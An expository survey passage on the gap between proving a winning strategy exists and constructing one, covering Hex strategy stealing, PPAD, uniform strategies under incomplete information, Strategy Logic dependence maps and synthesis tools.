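Computing a winning strategy can be much harder than it is in Rabin's game. There, player 2 could win with the help of an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program halts. Blass's *Complexity of winning strategies* (1972) studies infinite games in which a program can recognise at some finite stage of every play who has won. One player always has a winning strategy in such a game, but for some of these games even an oracle for all the truths of arithmetic would not be enough to compute one. The construction starts from a set A that is very hard to decide. Player 1 names a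 number n, player 2 must declare whether n is in A, and the rest of the game lets player 1 win if the answer is wrong. Anyone who could follow a winning strategy for player 2 could therefore decide whether any given number is in A.

Donald Martin proved in 1975 that all games with Borel winning conditions are determined, a very broad class that includes every LTL specification. Blass notes that without some restriction on the winning condition, it is possible that neither player has a winning strategy. Determinacy theorems like Martin's show that one of the players has a winning strategy, but that player still has to find it.

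### Stealing a strategy in Hex

In Hex, two players, Blue and Red, take turns placing a stone of their own colour on an empty cell of an n × n board of hexagons, usually 11 × 11. Blue moves first and tries to connect the left and right sides with a chain of blue stones, while Red tries to connect the top and bottom. The game has finitely many positions, so a computer could in principle find a winning strategy by searching all of them.

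The game can't end in a draw. When the board is full, Red has a chain if the red stones connected to the top side reach the bottom. If they don't, the blue stones along the border of this red region form a chain from left to right. The players can't both have a chain, because the two chains would have to cross.

Having an extra stone on the board also never hurts a player. *A Brief Review of Fixed Points, Hex Game and Hex Theorem* (2025) proves this by considering two cases. If the player's strategy requires a move on the cell where the extra stone already stands, the player can place a stone somewhere else, and that stone becomes the new extra one. If the strategy never requires that cell, the extra stone makes no difference.

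The proof that Blue can win is due to John Nash and goes by the name of strategy stealing:

1. Hex is finite and has no draws, so one of the players has a winning strategy.
2. Suppose it is Red, the second player, and call the strategy σ.
3. Blue starts by putting a stone anywhere, and from then on ignores it and plays as if Red had moved first. Blue answers each of Red's moves with the reply that σ prescribes, mirrored so that left and right take the place of top and bottom.
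4. If σ calls for the cell under the ignored stone, Blue puts a stone on any empty cell and ignores that one instead.
5. Blue's position is always the one that σ would have produced, plus one extra stone. Since σ wins and the extra stone can't hurt, Blue wins.
6. But Red was supposed to win with σ against any play by Blue. This is a contradiction, so Red has no winning strategy and Blue has one.

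The only instructions for Blue in this proof are in steps 3 and 4, and they refer to a strategy that, according to step 6, doesn't exist. Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza write in *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* (2026) that the theorem offers "not the slightest hint" of how to play.

On a 3 × 3 board, an explicit strategy is easy to state. Blue takes the centre cell, which touches two cells in the left column and two in the right column. Whenever Red takes one cell of either pair, Blue takes the other. This produces a blue chain of three stones. Anyone can check the strategy against all of Red's moves in a minute.

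Solving larger boards soon requires a computer. According to the University of Alberta, its researchers' Hex solver could determine the outcome of every opening move on the 7 × 7 board in ten minutes by 2010. The 8 × 8 board took 30 hours, 180 times as long, and many single openings on the 9 × 9 board took up to a month each. A later parallel program needed 111 days for the hardest 9 × 9 opening and 63 days for the first 10 × 10 opening to be solved. Fabiano and Hayward (2020), in *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune*, report that researchers know all the winning openings on boards up to 9 × 9, but only four on the 10 × 10 board. Nobody knows where a winning first move is for general board sizes.

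Complexity theory gives a reason to expect this difficulty. Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem solvable in polynomial memory. But his result is about arbitrary positions, so an undiscovered simple rule may still win from the empty board at every size.

The stealing argument also proves that the first player can win Bridg-It, a related game in which players draw lines between dots to connect opposite sides and draws are impossible. But in Bridg-It an efficient algorithm can determine the winner from any position, as Demer and Selinger (2025) point out in *On 3-terminal positions in Hex*. They describe both games as contests to connect two points of a network. Each cell joins at most two connections in Bridg-It and at most three in Hex, and this small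 change is enough to make the general problem PSPACE-complete. The difficulty of finding a strategy therefore comes from the game rather than from the stealing argument.

### When deciding is enough to construct

The stealing argument determines the winner only for the empty board, since the symmetry it depends on usually disappears after the first move. A player who could determine the winner from every position would have a strategy. On an 11 × 11 board, Blue would test at most 121 moves on each turn and choose one that leads to a position Blue can win from. Each move fills a cell, so the game must end, and if Blue has been in a winning position throughout, it ends with a blue chain.

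This method fails for games that never end. In the game for the two-client arbiter, the system can win from all eight positions in which it has not yet broken mutual exclusion. An arbiter that never grants anything stays in these positions forever and still loses, because the clients wait forever. A winning strategy must also make progress. The usual algorithms build one while working out which positions are winning, by recording which move brings the play closer to its goal.

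A solver that reports only who wins from each position can still be used to construct a strategy, at least in parity games, where the winner never needs memory. The procedure deletes one of the winner's moves, runs the solver again, and restores the move if the winner can no longer win from some position that was winning before. It does this for every move in turn, but never deletes the last move from a position. Because a memoryless winning strategy always survives, each position that the winner controls and can win from ends up with a single move, and these moves form the strategy. A game with m moves needs at most m extra runs of the solver, so constructing a strategy is at most m times harder than deciding whether one exists.

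Deciding who wins can still be slow. *Deciding regular games* (2024) gives algorithms that compute the winning positions for several kinds of infinite game on finite graphs, including coloured Muller games, in which the winner depends on which colours appear infinitely often. For a coloured Muller game with |V| positions, |E| moves and |C| colours, the algorithm takes time proportional to 2^|V| · |C| · |E|. The winner of a Muller game may need memory, so the deletion method works only once the positions include that memory. But Büchi and Landweber's theorem applies to all of these games, so a finite automaton can always carry out a winning strategy, which is a much stronger conclusion than determinacy.

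### When the answer is always yes

For some problems, deciding whether a solution exists is trivial and all the difficulty lies in finding one. An equilibrium is a strategy profile from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has one if players may choose their actions at random. One version of his proof defines a continuous rule that adjusts any profile by shifting probability towards actions that would have done better. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that the rule leaves some profile unchanged, and this profile is an equilibrium. (As Casco and colleagues note, Brouwer's theorem is equivalent to the fact that Hex has no draws.) The proof does not provide an efficient way to find the unchanged profile.

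When every game is known to have an equilibrium, an algorithm that decides whether one exists can always answer "yes", so its running time doesn't show how hard equilibria are to find. Complexity theorists instead use a class of search problems called PPAD. The problem that defines the class concerns a network of one-way links in which each point has at most one link in and one link out. Given a point with a link out but none in, the task is to find another point that has one of the two but not both. Such a point must exist, because a walk from the given point can't branch or revisit a point, so it must eventually end. But the network may have exponentially many points, described only by a small program that computes each point's neighbours, and the walk may pass through a large share of them.

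By 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou had proved that finding an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng had proved this even for two-player games. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems or proved that none exists. Checking a proposed equilibrium of a two-player game is easy by comparison, because it only requires calculating what each player would get from each alternative action and confirming that none is better.

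The model updates that Galimullin and colleagues discuss involve a different obstacle. In their example of the public announcement, the existence check works with models, while an update has to be an expression in a logic. A successful check may identify exactly which states should remain, which is one kind of witness. Making the announcement still requires a sentence that is true in those states and false in the others.

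Galimullin and colleagues therefore define a synthesis problem in which an algorithm, given a model and a target formula, must construct an update, written in some logic, that makes the formula true. They want designers to use the update as instructions for fixing the system. They would prefer to prove that an update exists by constructing it, but they leave open when this is possible. Results in the logics of knowledge that inspired their proposal give some reason for caution. Asking whether a suitable public announcement exists makes even simple logics undecidable, while the same question is decidable for a richer class of updates that includes private announcements.

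### What a witness is good for

Four claims support constructing a strategy even when proving that one exists would be easier: agents can execute the strategy, other people can check it, they can inspect it for properties that the specification left out, and they can reuse it. Each claim is true only under certain conditions.

We can know that robot 1 can keep the carriage away from position 1 without knowing when it should push. The rule "wait at 0, push at 2" specifies when. But even a precise rule may be impossible to follow. In Rabin's game, "reply with the smallest positive j for which i + j is outside S" completely describes a winning strategy for player 2, but player 2 can't compute j. A robot that can't distinguish positions 0 and 2 can't follow its rule either, even though the rule is trivial to compute. The strategy therefore has to be a program that uses only what the agent can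 observe.

Verifying a given strategy is usually much easier than finding one, and it lets people rely on a strategy from a source they don't trust. In Hex, for example, earlier researchers had conjectured that five of the eight ways to intrude into a certain pattern are never the only winning move. Demer and Selinger refuted this by constructing, for each of the eight, a position in which that intrusion is the only winning move. Readers can check these positions with a Hex solver without understanding the theory used to construct them.

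But a strategy may be too large to check. The University of Alberta has published proof trees for all the 7 × 7 Hex openings, which give a winning reply to each of the opponent's moves, and such trees grow rapidly with the board. If every winning Hex position had a strategy that was short and quick to check, then PSPACE would equal NP, the class of problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Most complexity theorists think the two classes differ. A proof that a strategy exists can even be easier to check than the strategy itself. The strategy-stealing argument takes a few minutes to read, and it is a better way to settle doubts about whether the first player can win on a 9 × 9 board than the output of a search that ran for months. The search is still useful because it confirms that a particular way of playing wins.

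An engineer can see by inspecting the alternating arbiter that it makes grants nobody requested, but can't see this from a proof that the specification is realisable. Casco and colleagues study a similar question about Hex, which is how short a winning chain the first player can guarantee. The stealing argument gives no information about this length. On the 5 × 5 board it is seven stones, as another researcher conjectured in 2004, and the proof required a case analysis of all the opening moves. On an infinitely long strip of the same width, the first player can guarantee a chain of five.

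Engineers gain little from inspecting a strategy that is too complicated to follow, as the larger synthesised bus arbiters are. For this reason, Galimullin and colleagues suggest that an algorithm should look for the smallest update that works.

The claim that a strategy can be reused needs the most qualification. A winning strategy for 7 × 7 Hex doesn't win on the 8 × 8 board, but parts of a strategy often carry over better than the whole. The paired cells of the 3 × 3 strategy connect stones on a Hex board of any size, and solvers look for such patterns to detect wins early. A designer could also reuse the updates that Galimullin and colleagues propose, applying the same update to many models and verifying its effect on each.

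A strategy is also useful when the system changes. Suppose the designers of Anna and Brita's contract let either party reject the swap. The old proof that Anna could force the swap no longer applies, and on its own it doesn't show whether she still can. If Anna has an explicit strategy, a model checker can run it against the new contract and return a trace in which Brita rejects the swap. This doesn't prove that all of Anna's other strategies fail, but it shows the designers how this one fails.

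### Trying every strategy

One might object that this distinction makes no practical difference for finite systems. A finite system has finitely many positions and moves, so if a strategy exists, an engineer can find it by checking candidates one by one. A proof that a strategy exists would then be as good as the strategy itself.

The objection is correct about some systems, including parity games, where it is enough to list the memoryless strategies. Even then, a game with 100 positions and two moves at each has 2^100 such strategies, or about 10^30. Checking a billion per second would take about forty trillion years. The algorithms for parity games are useful because they don't search this way. For Hex, decades of work on better search methods have only slightly increased the size of board that can be solved.

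The method also assumes that the list of candidates is finite, but even a system with only two positions has infinitely many strategies, because a strategy may depend on the whole history. Listing them is guaranteed to end only if there is a proven limit on how much memory a winning strategy could need. Büchi and Landweber's theorem gives such a limit for a single controller that sees everything, but none exists in general for teams whose members see different things. Poonen cites a proof by Robert Hearn that team games with imperfect information can be undecidable even with finitely many positions.

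Finally, the method needs a way to check each candidate. In Rabin's game, after player 1 opens with 3, player 2 has only five replies to consider, and one of them is sure to win. This short list doesn't help player 2, who has no general method of confirming that a reply wins.

When the method works, it constructs a strategy the engineer can use, which serves as a witness that one exists. The engineer will want to know how much work the construction takes before accepting only a proof that a strategy exists.

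### When a yes or no is enough

People who don't intend to carry out a strategy often need to know only whether one exists. A designer who wants assurance that unauthorised users can't open a door needs to know that no strategy for opening it exists. Galimullin and colleagues similarly propose checking that no possible update can make a system unsafe. If an attack does exist, the designer will usually want to see it, since a repair has to block that attack in particular. A manager deciding whether to fund a project may also need to know only whether the requirements are realisable.

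As Demer and Selinger explain, the first player in Hex has an advantage both in theory and in practice, so tournaments use a swap rule that lets the second player take over the first player's colour after the first move. The organisers didn't have to know a winning strategy to see that the game needed this rule. Under the rule, the second player can always win in theory, because one of the two colours must be winning after any first move. On a large board, the second player usually has to guess which one.

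A proof that a winning strategy exists can also shorten the search for one. Fabiano and Hayward mention that some of the rules Hex programs use to skip moves are based on strategy-stealing arguments. In the simplest case, once a program has proved that every opening but one loses, the remaining one must win. The program still has to search the positions after that opening to find out how to win from there.

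## What a strategy may depend on

Even a winning rule that is easy to compute is useless if it depends on information the agent doesn't have when it acts. The missing information may be a fact about the current state that the agent's sensors don't detect, such as the code of a safe. It may also be what another agent would have done in a situation that never arose, which no sensor could detect.

### A safe with two possible codes

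Jamroga gives the example of a guard who sets the code of a safe to 0 or 1 each morning. Later, a robber who doesn't know the code types in one digit. The right digit opens the safe, and the wrong one sets off an alarm. The model has five states: the start, "code 0", "code 1", "open" and "alarm". It has an indistinguishability relation for each agent, which lists the pairs of states that look the same to that agent. The robber can't distinguish "code 0" from "code 1". The same actions must be available to him in both states, since otherwise he could work out the code from which actions he has.

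The definition of ATL doesn't use this relation, so ⟨⟨r⟩⟩ F open, where r is the robber, is true at the start. The witness is the strategy "type 0 if the code is 0, and type 1 if the code is 1". Jamroga points out that adding a knowledge operator to ATL doesn't solve the problem. Kᵣ φ means that φ is true in every state that the robber can't distinguish from the current one. At the start he knows which state he is in, so Kᵣ ⟨⟨r⟩⟩ F open is also true there, which means that, by these definitions, he knows he can open the safe.

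The usual remedy is to allow only uniform strategies. A memoryless strategy is uniform if it prescribes the same action in any two states that the agent can't tell apart. A strategy that uses the history is uniform if it prescribes the same action after any two indistinguishable histories, meaning histories of the same length that look the same to the agent at every step. The histories "start, code 0" and "start, code 1" look the same to the robber, so under a uniform strategy the robber types the same digit after both. The guard may have chosen the other digit, so no uniform strategy guarantees from the start state that the safe will open.

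Uniform strategies still allow agents to learn. If a wrong digit simply left the safe shut, the robber could type 0 and then, if necessary, type 1. This strategy is uniform and always opens the safe within two attempts. It doesn't work in Jamroga's model because the robber finds out that 0 was wrong only when the alarm goes off.

### Knowing that a strategy wins

Suppose the guard has set the code to 0. The strategy "always type 0" is uniform, the robber can carry it out, and it opens the safe. If the guard had chosen 1, "always type 1" would open it. So each state has a uniform strategy that opens the safe, but no uniform strategy opens it in both.

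Philosophers describe this difference with the terms *de dicto* (about a statement) and *de re* (about a thing). An agent knows de dicto that it has a winning strategy if it knows that the statement "I have a winning strategy" is true. It has the corresponding knowledge de re if it knows of a particular strategy that this strategy wins. Formally, the two differ in the order of the quantifiers:

- De dicto: for every state that the agent considers possible, there is a uniform strategy that wins from that state.
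- De re: there is a uniform strategy that wins from every state that the agent considers possible.

The specification of the clairvoyant arbiter was unrealisable because of the same difference in order.

Jamroga also distinguishes objective from subjective ability. An agent is objectively able to reach a goal if some uniform strategy reaches it from the actual state, even if the agent couldn't tell which strategy that is. Subjective ability requires the strategy to succeed from every state the agent considers possible, so for a single agent it is the de re condition. In one of his examples, a doctor's patient has symptoms that fit two diseases, each with its own treatment. The doctor is objectively able to cure the patient at once, since one of the treatments will work and she can give either. Subjectively, she can cure the patient only by first ordering a blood test.

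A system's designer can choose the strategy, so the agent doesn't have to find it or know why it works. But a designer who programs a safe-opening robot in advance doesn't know the code either, and so needs one strategy that works for both possible codes. Objective ability is enough only if the designer knows the agent's starting state.

### Constructive knowledge

The ordinary knowledge operator can't express the de re condition, because Kₐ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ γ considers the possible states one at a time and allows a different strategy for each. In 2007 Jamroga and Thomas Ågotnes proposed another operator, constructive knowledge, written 𝕂ₐ. They evaluate formulas in sets of states instead of single states:

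- ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ γ is true in a set Q if agent a has one uniform strategy for which every outcome from every state in Q satisfies γ.
- 𝕂ₐ φ is true in Q if φ is true in the set of all states that a can't distinguish from some state in Q.

A formula is true in a single state q if it is true in the set {q}. In the example, ⟨⟨r⟩⟩ F open is true in {code 0} because the robber can type 0. To evaluate 𝕂ᵣ ⟨⟨r⟩⟩ F open in {code 0}, we enlarge the set to {code 0, code 1} and look for one uniform strategy that opens the safe from both states. No such strategy exists, so the formula is false. But Kᵣ ⟨⟨r⟩⟩ F open is true, because it requires only that ⟨⟨r⟩⟩ F open be true in {code 0} and in {code 1} separately.

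For a group, it also matters who knows that a strategy works. In one of Jamroga's versions of the carriage example, robot 1 can't distinguish position 0 from position 2, and robot 2 can't distinguish position 0 from position 1. The carriage is at 0 and the robots want to keep it out of position 1. They will succeed if both wait forever, which each can do without observing the carriage's position. But robot 2 considers it possible that the carriage is already at 1, so it doesn't know that waiting works. Robot 1 considers only positions 0 and 2 possible, and waiting works from either position if both robots do it. The formula 𝕂₁ ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G ¬pos1 is therefore true, and robot 1 could act as a leader and tell robot 2 to wait.

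The robots would also know what to do if they pooled their observations, since together they can identify every position. Jamroga comments that a group whose members share all their information and coordinate fully is in a way a single agent.

### Why uniform strategies are harder to compute

The algorithms for games with full information work backwards from the goal, one round at a time. This method relies on the equivalence

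⟨⟨a⟩⟩ F φ ↔ φ ∨ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ X ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ F φ.

Jamroga shows that the equivalence fails when agents have incomplete information, and considers this one of the main reasons verification algorithms for such agents are hard to construct.

The doctor example shows how the equivalence fails for memoryless strategies. By ordering the test, she can reach in one step a situation in which she knows how to cure the patient, because with the result in front of her she can identify a winning strategy, such as "always give treatment 1". But once she puts the result away, the patient looks the same as before the test, and a memoryless uniform strategy must prescribe the same action at both times. She would either order tests forever or give a treatment that she fixed before seeing any result. So the right-hand side of the equivalence is true and the left-hand side is false. If the doctor has a memory, "test first,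 then treat according to the result" is a single uniform strategy that works for both diseases.

When a solver chooses the agent's action in one position, it also fixes the action in every position that looks the same to the agent, including ones the play may reach much later. The solver therefore can't settle the agent's actions one position at a time.

### Strategies as objects

Formulas of ATL say that a group has a strategy, but they have no names for strategies and can't use the same strategy twice. Strategy Logic adds variables for them. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Nir Piterman introduced the first version in 2007 for two players who take turns. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, generalise it to any number of agents who act at the same time. Their logic adds three constructs to LTL, which can be written as follows:

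- ∃x: there is a strategy x.
- ∀x: for every strategy x.
- (a, x): agent a follows strategy x.

The statement that robot 1 can keep the carriage out of position 1 becomes ∃x ∀y (robot 1, x)(robot 2, y) G ¬pos1. Two agents can also share a strategy. For example, ∃x ∀z (a, x)(b, x)(c, z) G ¬fail means that a and b can avoid failure by both following x, whatever c does. In a later paper also called *Reasoning About Strategies*, Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2017) note that the 2007 logic could not describe the strategy-stealing argument for Hex because it didn't let players share a strategy.

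The order of the quantifiers determines which strategies may depend on which. Čermák, Lomuscio and Murano (2015), in *Verifying and Synthesising Multi-Agent Systems against One-Goal Strategy Logic Specifications*, use the example of rock-paper-scissors, which two players repeat until one of them wins. The formula

∀x ∃y (player 1, x)(player 2, y) G (¬win1 ∧ ¬win2)

is true, because for every strategy x there is a strategy y that always makes the same move as x, so that every round is a draw. If ∃y comes before ∀x, the formula is false. Player 2 then has to fix a strategy first, and some strategy of player 1 beats it in the first round.

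### Dependence maps

In ordinary logic, the statement "for every number x there is a larger number y" is true because a function such as f(x) = x + 1 produces a suitable y from each x. Logicians call f a Skolem function. Gardy, Bouyer and Markey (2017), in *Dependences in Strategy Logic*, follow Mogavero and his co-authors in treating strategies the same way. A dependence map takes one strategy for each ∀ variable and returns one strategy for each ∃ variable. A formula is true if some dependence map makes the part after the quantifiers true for every choice of the ∀ strategies. In the usual semantics, the only restriction on the map is that each ∃ strategy may depend only on the ∀ strategies quantified before it. Gardy and his co-authors call these maps classic.

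A dependence map is a witness for the formula, but its inputs are whole strategies, each of which gives an action for every one of infinitely many histories. An agent in a running system never receives another agent's whole strategy and can at most see the actions the other agent takes during the play.

### Copying a move that nobody makes

The following game, which Gardy and colleagues use as an example, shows what can go wrong. Agent a moves first and goes left or right. On the left, agent b chooses whether the game ends in outcome 1 or outcome 2. On the right, agent c makes this choice. The formula is

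∀y ∃z ∀x ∀x′ [ (a, x)(b, y)(c, z) F p1 ∨ (a, x′)(b, y)(c, z) F p2 ],

where p1 and p2 stand for the two outcomes. It means that for every strategy y of agent b, agent c has a strategy z with the following property. Take any two strategies x and x′ of agent a. Then the game ends in outcome 1 when a follows x, or it ends in outcome 2 when a follows x′.

The formula is true because z can choose on the right whatever y would choose on the left. If y would choose outcome 1, both sides lead to 1, so the game ends in 1 when a follows x. If y would choose outcome 2, both sides lead to 2, so the game ends in 2 when a follows x′.

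But agent c moves only if agent a has gone right, and then agent b never gets a turn. To follow z, c has to copy the move b would have made on the left, which c cannot learn by watching the play.

Agent c also has no other strategy that avoids the problem. Suppose that c always chooses outcome 1 on the right, that b would choose outcome 2, and that x goes left while x′ goes right. The game then ends in 2 under x and in 1 under x′, so both halves of the formula fail. If c always chooses outcome 2 instead, both halves fail when b would choose outcome 1 and x goes right while x′ goes left. The strategy that the formula requires exists, but c would need a copy of b's program to follow it.

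### Behavioural dependence

Mogavero and his co-authors identified the kind of dependence that avoids this problem. They called it elementary in 2011 and behavioural in their later work, because it corresponds to a concept of that name in game theory. Suppose that a dependence map produces the strategy y, and consider any history h. The map is behavioural if it satisfies this condition:

For each h, the action the map gives y after h depends only on the actions that the ∀ strategies quantified before y prescribe after h and after every earlier part of h.

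The action that y prescribes after h may therefore depend on what those strategies prescribe along h, but not on what they would prescribe elsewhere. The map for rock-paper-scissors is behavioural because in the fifth round, for example, player 2 needs to know only what player 1 plays in that round. The map for agents a, b and c is not behavioural, because c's action after a goes right depends on b's action after a goes left.

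Behavioural maps are the kind that engineers can implement, because a program can compute the strategy one step at a time. At each step, the program receives the other agents' latest actions and returns an action, as in reactive synthesis.

However, an agent can follow the resulting strategy only if two further conditions hold. First, the agent must know any current moves of the other agents that the strategy uses, because the definition lets y depend on what the other strategies prescribe after h itself. An arbiter that reads the requests before it sets the grants has this information, but a player of rock-paper-scissors doesn't, because both players show their hands at once. The formula with ∀x before ∃y is therefore true for that game but doesn't help player 2. If agents act at the same time, the designer should write ∃y before ∀x. Second, the agent must be able to observe everything the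 strategy uses. The definition of behavioural dependence contains no indistinguishability relation, so a behavioural strategy can still fail to be uniform, as the robber's rule for the safe does.

In LTL synthesis, if the system has no winning strategy, then the environment has a counterstrategy. Gardy and colleagues prove that when the semantics is restricted to behavioural maps, a formula and its negation can both lack a witness. In the game with agents a, b and c, the formula has no behavioural witness because c would have to copy a move that has not been made. The negation has no witness of any kind because the formula is true in the usual semantics. A tool that searched for behavioural strategies could therefore correctly report that none exist but be unable to show the designer a way to defeat them all.

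### What a single goal guarantees

In Strategy Logic, a goal consists of an assignment of strategies to all the agents followed by an LTL formula. The formula for agents a, b and c has two goals, and the strategy z must work in both. One-Goal Strategy Logic, or SL[1G], allows only one goal after each block of quantifiers. It can express everything that ATL\* can, and more. Mogavero and colleagues proved that every true formula of SL[1G] has a behavioural witness.

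Gardy and his co-authors give a proof that also produces the strategies. They turn the formula and the model into a game between two players, one for the ∃ variables and one for the ∀ variables. In each state, the players choose one action for each variable in the order of the quantifiers. The goal then determines which agent performs which action, and the play moves to the next state. A deterministic parity automaton tracks whether the play satisfies the LTL formula.

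The result is a parity game, so one player has a memoryless winning strategy, which depends only on the current state of the model, the state of the automaton, and the actions already chosen in the current round. Because the strategy can't depend on actions in other histories, it gives a behavioural map. If the ∃ player wins, this map is a witness for the formula, and if the ∀ player wins, the corresponding map is a witness for its negation. For formulas with a single goal, a designer therefore always gets either a strategy or a counterstrategy.

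This guarantee does not extend to the larger fragments that Gardy and colleagues examine:

| Formulas | Behavioural witness whenever the formula is true? |
|---|---|
| ATL\* | Yes |
| One goal, SL[1G] | Yes |
| Several goals joined by "and", SL[CG] | No |
| Several goals joined by "or", SL[DG] | No |
| Any Boolean combination of goals, SL[BG] | No |

The two negative results for "and" and "or" contradict a claim that Mogavero, Murano and Luigi Sauro published in 2013. According to Gardy and colleagues, the earlier proof used much the same game, but the ∃ player may need memory when there are several goals. The player can then remember actions chosen in earlier rounds for variables later in the formula, and the definition of behavioural dependence does not allow the player to use this information.

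Gardy and colleagues therefore define a more permissive kind of dependence, called timeline dependence. It also allows the action after h to depend on what all the ∀ strategies, including those quantified later, prescribed at earlier points of h. Agent c then no longer needs any information about b. When a has gone right, c chooses outcome 1 if x goes right at the start and outcome 2 if x goes left. For a fragment called SL[EG], which contains all the formulas whose goals are joined only by "and" or only by "or", they prove that either a formula or its negation has a timeline witness, but not both.

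They consider timeline dependence especially relevant to reactive synthesis, where agents do base their decisions on what they could observe along the current history. This is convincing for a single goal, although the choice between the two definitions makes no difference there. It is less clear with several goals. When agent c sees a go right, a may be following x or x′, and the move doesn't reveal which. Agent c needs to choose outcome 1 in one case and may need to choose outcome 2 in the other. An engineer using a timeline witness has to check that the agent will receive this information.

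The restriction to one goal also greatly reduces the computation needed for synthesis. In full Strategy Logic, the model-checking algorithm removes strategy quantifiers one by one, and each removal can make its automaton exponentially larger. Mogavero and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in general. With behavioural strategies, the algorithm can choose actions step by step instead of whole strategies. Model checking for SL[1G] is therefore 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the formula, the same as for ATL\*, and takes only polynomial time in the size of the model. However, SL[1G] cannot express conditions that compare several plays, such as the definition of an equilibrium.

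### Synthesising a fair scheduler

Čermák, Lomuscio and Murano built a tool for SL[1G], called MCMAS-SL[1G], that checks formulas and on request constructs the strategies for all the quantified variables. They tested it on a scheduler that gives several processes access to a shared resource. The specification for n processes is

∃x ∀y₁ ... ∀yₙ (scheduler, x)(process 1, y₁) ... (process n, yₙ) ⋀ᵢ G (waitingᵢ → F ¬waitingᵢ).

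It means that the scheduler has a strategy under which no process waits forever, whatever the processes do.

The tool constructs the strategies by solving the same kind of parity game, in which two players choose an action for each variable in turn. The system changes state only after they have chosen an action for every variable, so the automaton has to pause until then.

The specification is a conjunction with one part for each process, so Čermák and colleagues also tried an optimised version that builds a separate automaton for each part. This helps because several automata for short formulas can be much smaller than one automaton for a long formula. Both versions produced correct schedulers wherever they finished. The times below are for a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory:

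| Processes | Reachable states | Basic version | Optimised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.09 seconds | 0.12 seconds |
| 3 | 21 | 10 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 4 | 49 | 10.5 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| 5 | 113 | 8.2 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 6 | 257 | out of memory | 23.9 hours |

Although the system with six processes is tiny, the optimised version needed almost a day, and spent about 90 per cent of that time solving the game. This is mainly because each additional process in the scheduler experiment also adds a quantifier and another condition to the formula, and running time grows much faster with the size of the formula than with the size of the model. With a specification of fixed length, the same tool handled models with about 100,000 reachable states.

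The experiment also doesn't test what SL[1G] adds to ATL\*. In this specification ∃x comes first, so the scheduler's strategy can't depend on the strategies of the processes, and the formula is equivalent to an ATL\* formula that begins with ⟨⟨scheduler⟩⟩. Čermák and colleagues present their tool as the first that could verify ATL\* specifications, so the result was new in 2015. A specification with ∃ after ∀, like the one for rock-paper-scissors, would have tested how the tool handles dependence.

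### Synthesising uniform strategies

MCMAS-SL[1G] assumes that every agent sees the complete state of the system, so the scheduler it constructs may use information that a real scheduler would not have. *MCMAS-SLK* (Čermák, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier model checker, for Strategy Logic with knowledge operators, that does not make this assumption. An agent's action depends only on its own local state, so every strategy the tool constructs is uniform. The strategies are also memoryless, because model checking is undecidable when agents have both incomplete information and perfect memory. The tool can return strategies that satisfy a true specification, and for a false one it returns strategies for the ∀ variables as a counterexample.

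The tool's performance depends heavily on whether it has to find strategies or only check a property against all of them. One test used a protocol that lets a group of cryptographers find out whether one of them paid for dinner, without learning who. All the strategy quantifiers in the test's specification are universal, so the tool did not have to find any strategies. It verified the protocol for 17 cryptographers, with 9.4 million reachable states, in about 13 minutes.

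In the other test, the tool had to construct a protocol for dividing a cake fairly among agents who each try to get a large piece. With two agents, it succeeded for a cake of size 2 but failed for a cake of size 3, whose model has only 29 reachable states. The encoding needed 105 Boolean variables, most of them to represent strategies, and the data structures grew to about a billion nodes. The specification is demanding because it refers to all the equilibria among the agents, so simpler goals may well allow larger models.

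The tool returns uniform strategies, but an agent does not necessarily know that they win. The tool evaluates ∃x in a given state and requires the strategy to succeed only from that state (objective ability). Its language also allows knowledge operators only in front of formulas in which every strategy variable is quantified. A user can therefore write "the robber knows that there is a strategy x that opens the safe" (the de dicto statement), but not "there is a strategy x of which the robber knows that it opens the safe". A designer can work around this limitation by adding a start state from which the environment chooses among the possible initial states, as the guard does when he sets the code. A strategy that wins from the start state must then win whatever the environment chooses.

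## Programs for agents that see different things

When several agents cooperate on one goal, the witness consists of a separate program for each agent, and each program can use only what its own agent has observed.

Suppose that at every step the environment gives agent 1 a bit x₁ and agent 2 a bit x₂, and that neither agent sees the other's bit. Agent 1 sets an output bit y₁, and the specification is

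G (y₁ ↔ x₂),

so agent 1 must output agent 2's bit at once. A central controller that reads both bits can satisfy this by copying x₂ to y₁, but separate agents can't. Consider two runs in which x₁ is always 0, while x₂ is always 0 in one run and always 1 in the other. Agent 1 sees the same inputs in both runs, so its first output is the same in both, and wrong in one of them.

This proof has to compare two runs, because no single behaviour of the environment defeats every pair of programs. If x₂ is always 0, an agent 1 that always outputs 0 succeeds. For any other fixed strategy of the environment, the right sequence of outputs can likewise be built into agent 1's program. The specification is therefore unrealisable but has no counterstrategy. Büchi and Landweber's theorem guarantees either an implementation or a counterstrategy for a single controller that sees everything, but for separate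 agents there may be neither.

### Architectures

Pnueli and Rosner (1990) posed the general problem, called distributed synthesis, in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*. Given a specification and an architecture, the task is to find a finite-state program for each agent so that the programs together satisfy the specification however the environment behaves.

An architecture describes who can send information to whom. In *Uniform Distributed Synthesis*, Finkbeiner and Schewe define it as a directed graph whose nodes are the agents and the environment. Each edge carries variables that its source node sets and its target node reads. The same variable may appear on several edges leaving a node to represent a broadcast. Some agents may already have a fixed program, and the algorithm constructs programs for the others.

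Adding a link can make a specification realisable. Suppose agent 2 can send agent 1 messages that take one step to arrive. The formula above is still unrealisable, but G (x₂ ↔ X y₁), which allows agent 1 to output x₂'s value one step later, becomes realisable. Agent 2 forwards its bit, and agent 1 outputs the bit when it arrives.

### Two agents and a Turing machine

Pnueli and Rosner proved that no algorithm can decide, for every LTL specification and every architecture, whether a solution exists. The problem is already undecidable for two agents when the environment sends a variable a to agent 1 and a variable b to agent 2, and neither agent sees the other's input or output. Finkbeiner and Schewe call this architecture A0 and give a short version of the proof.

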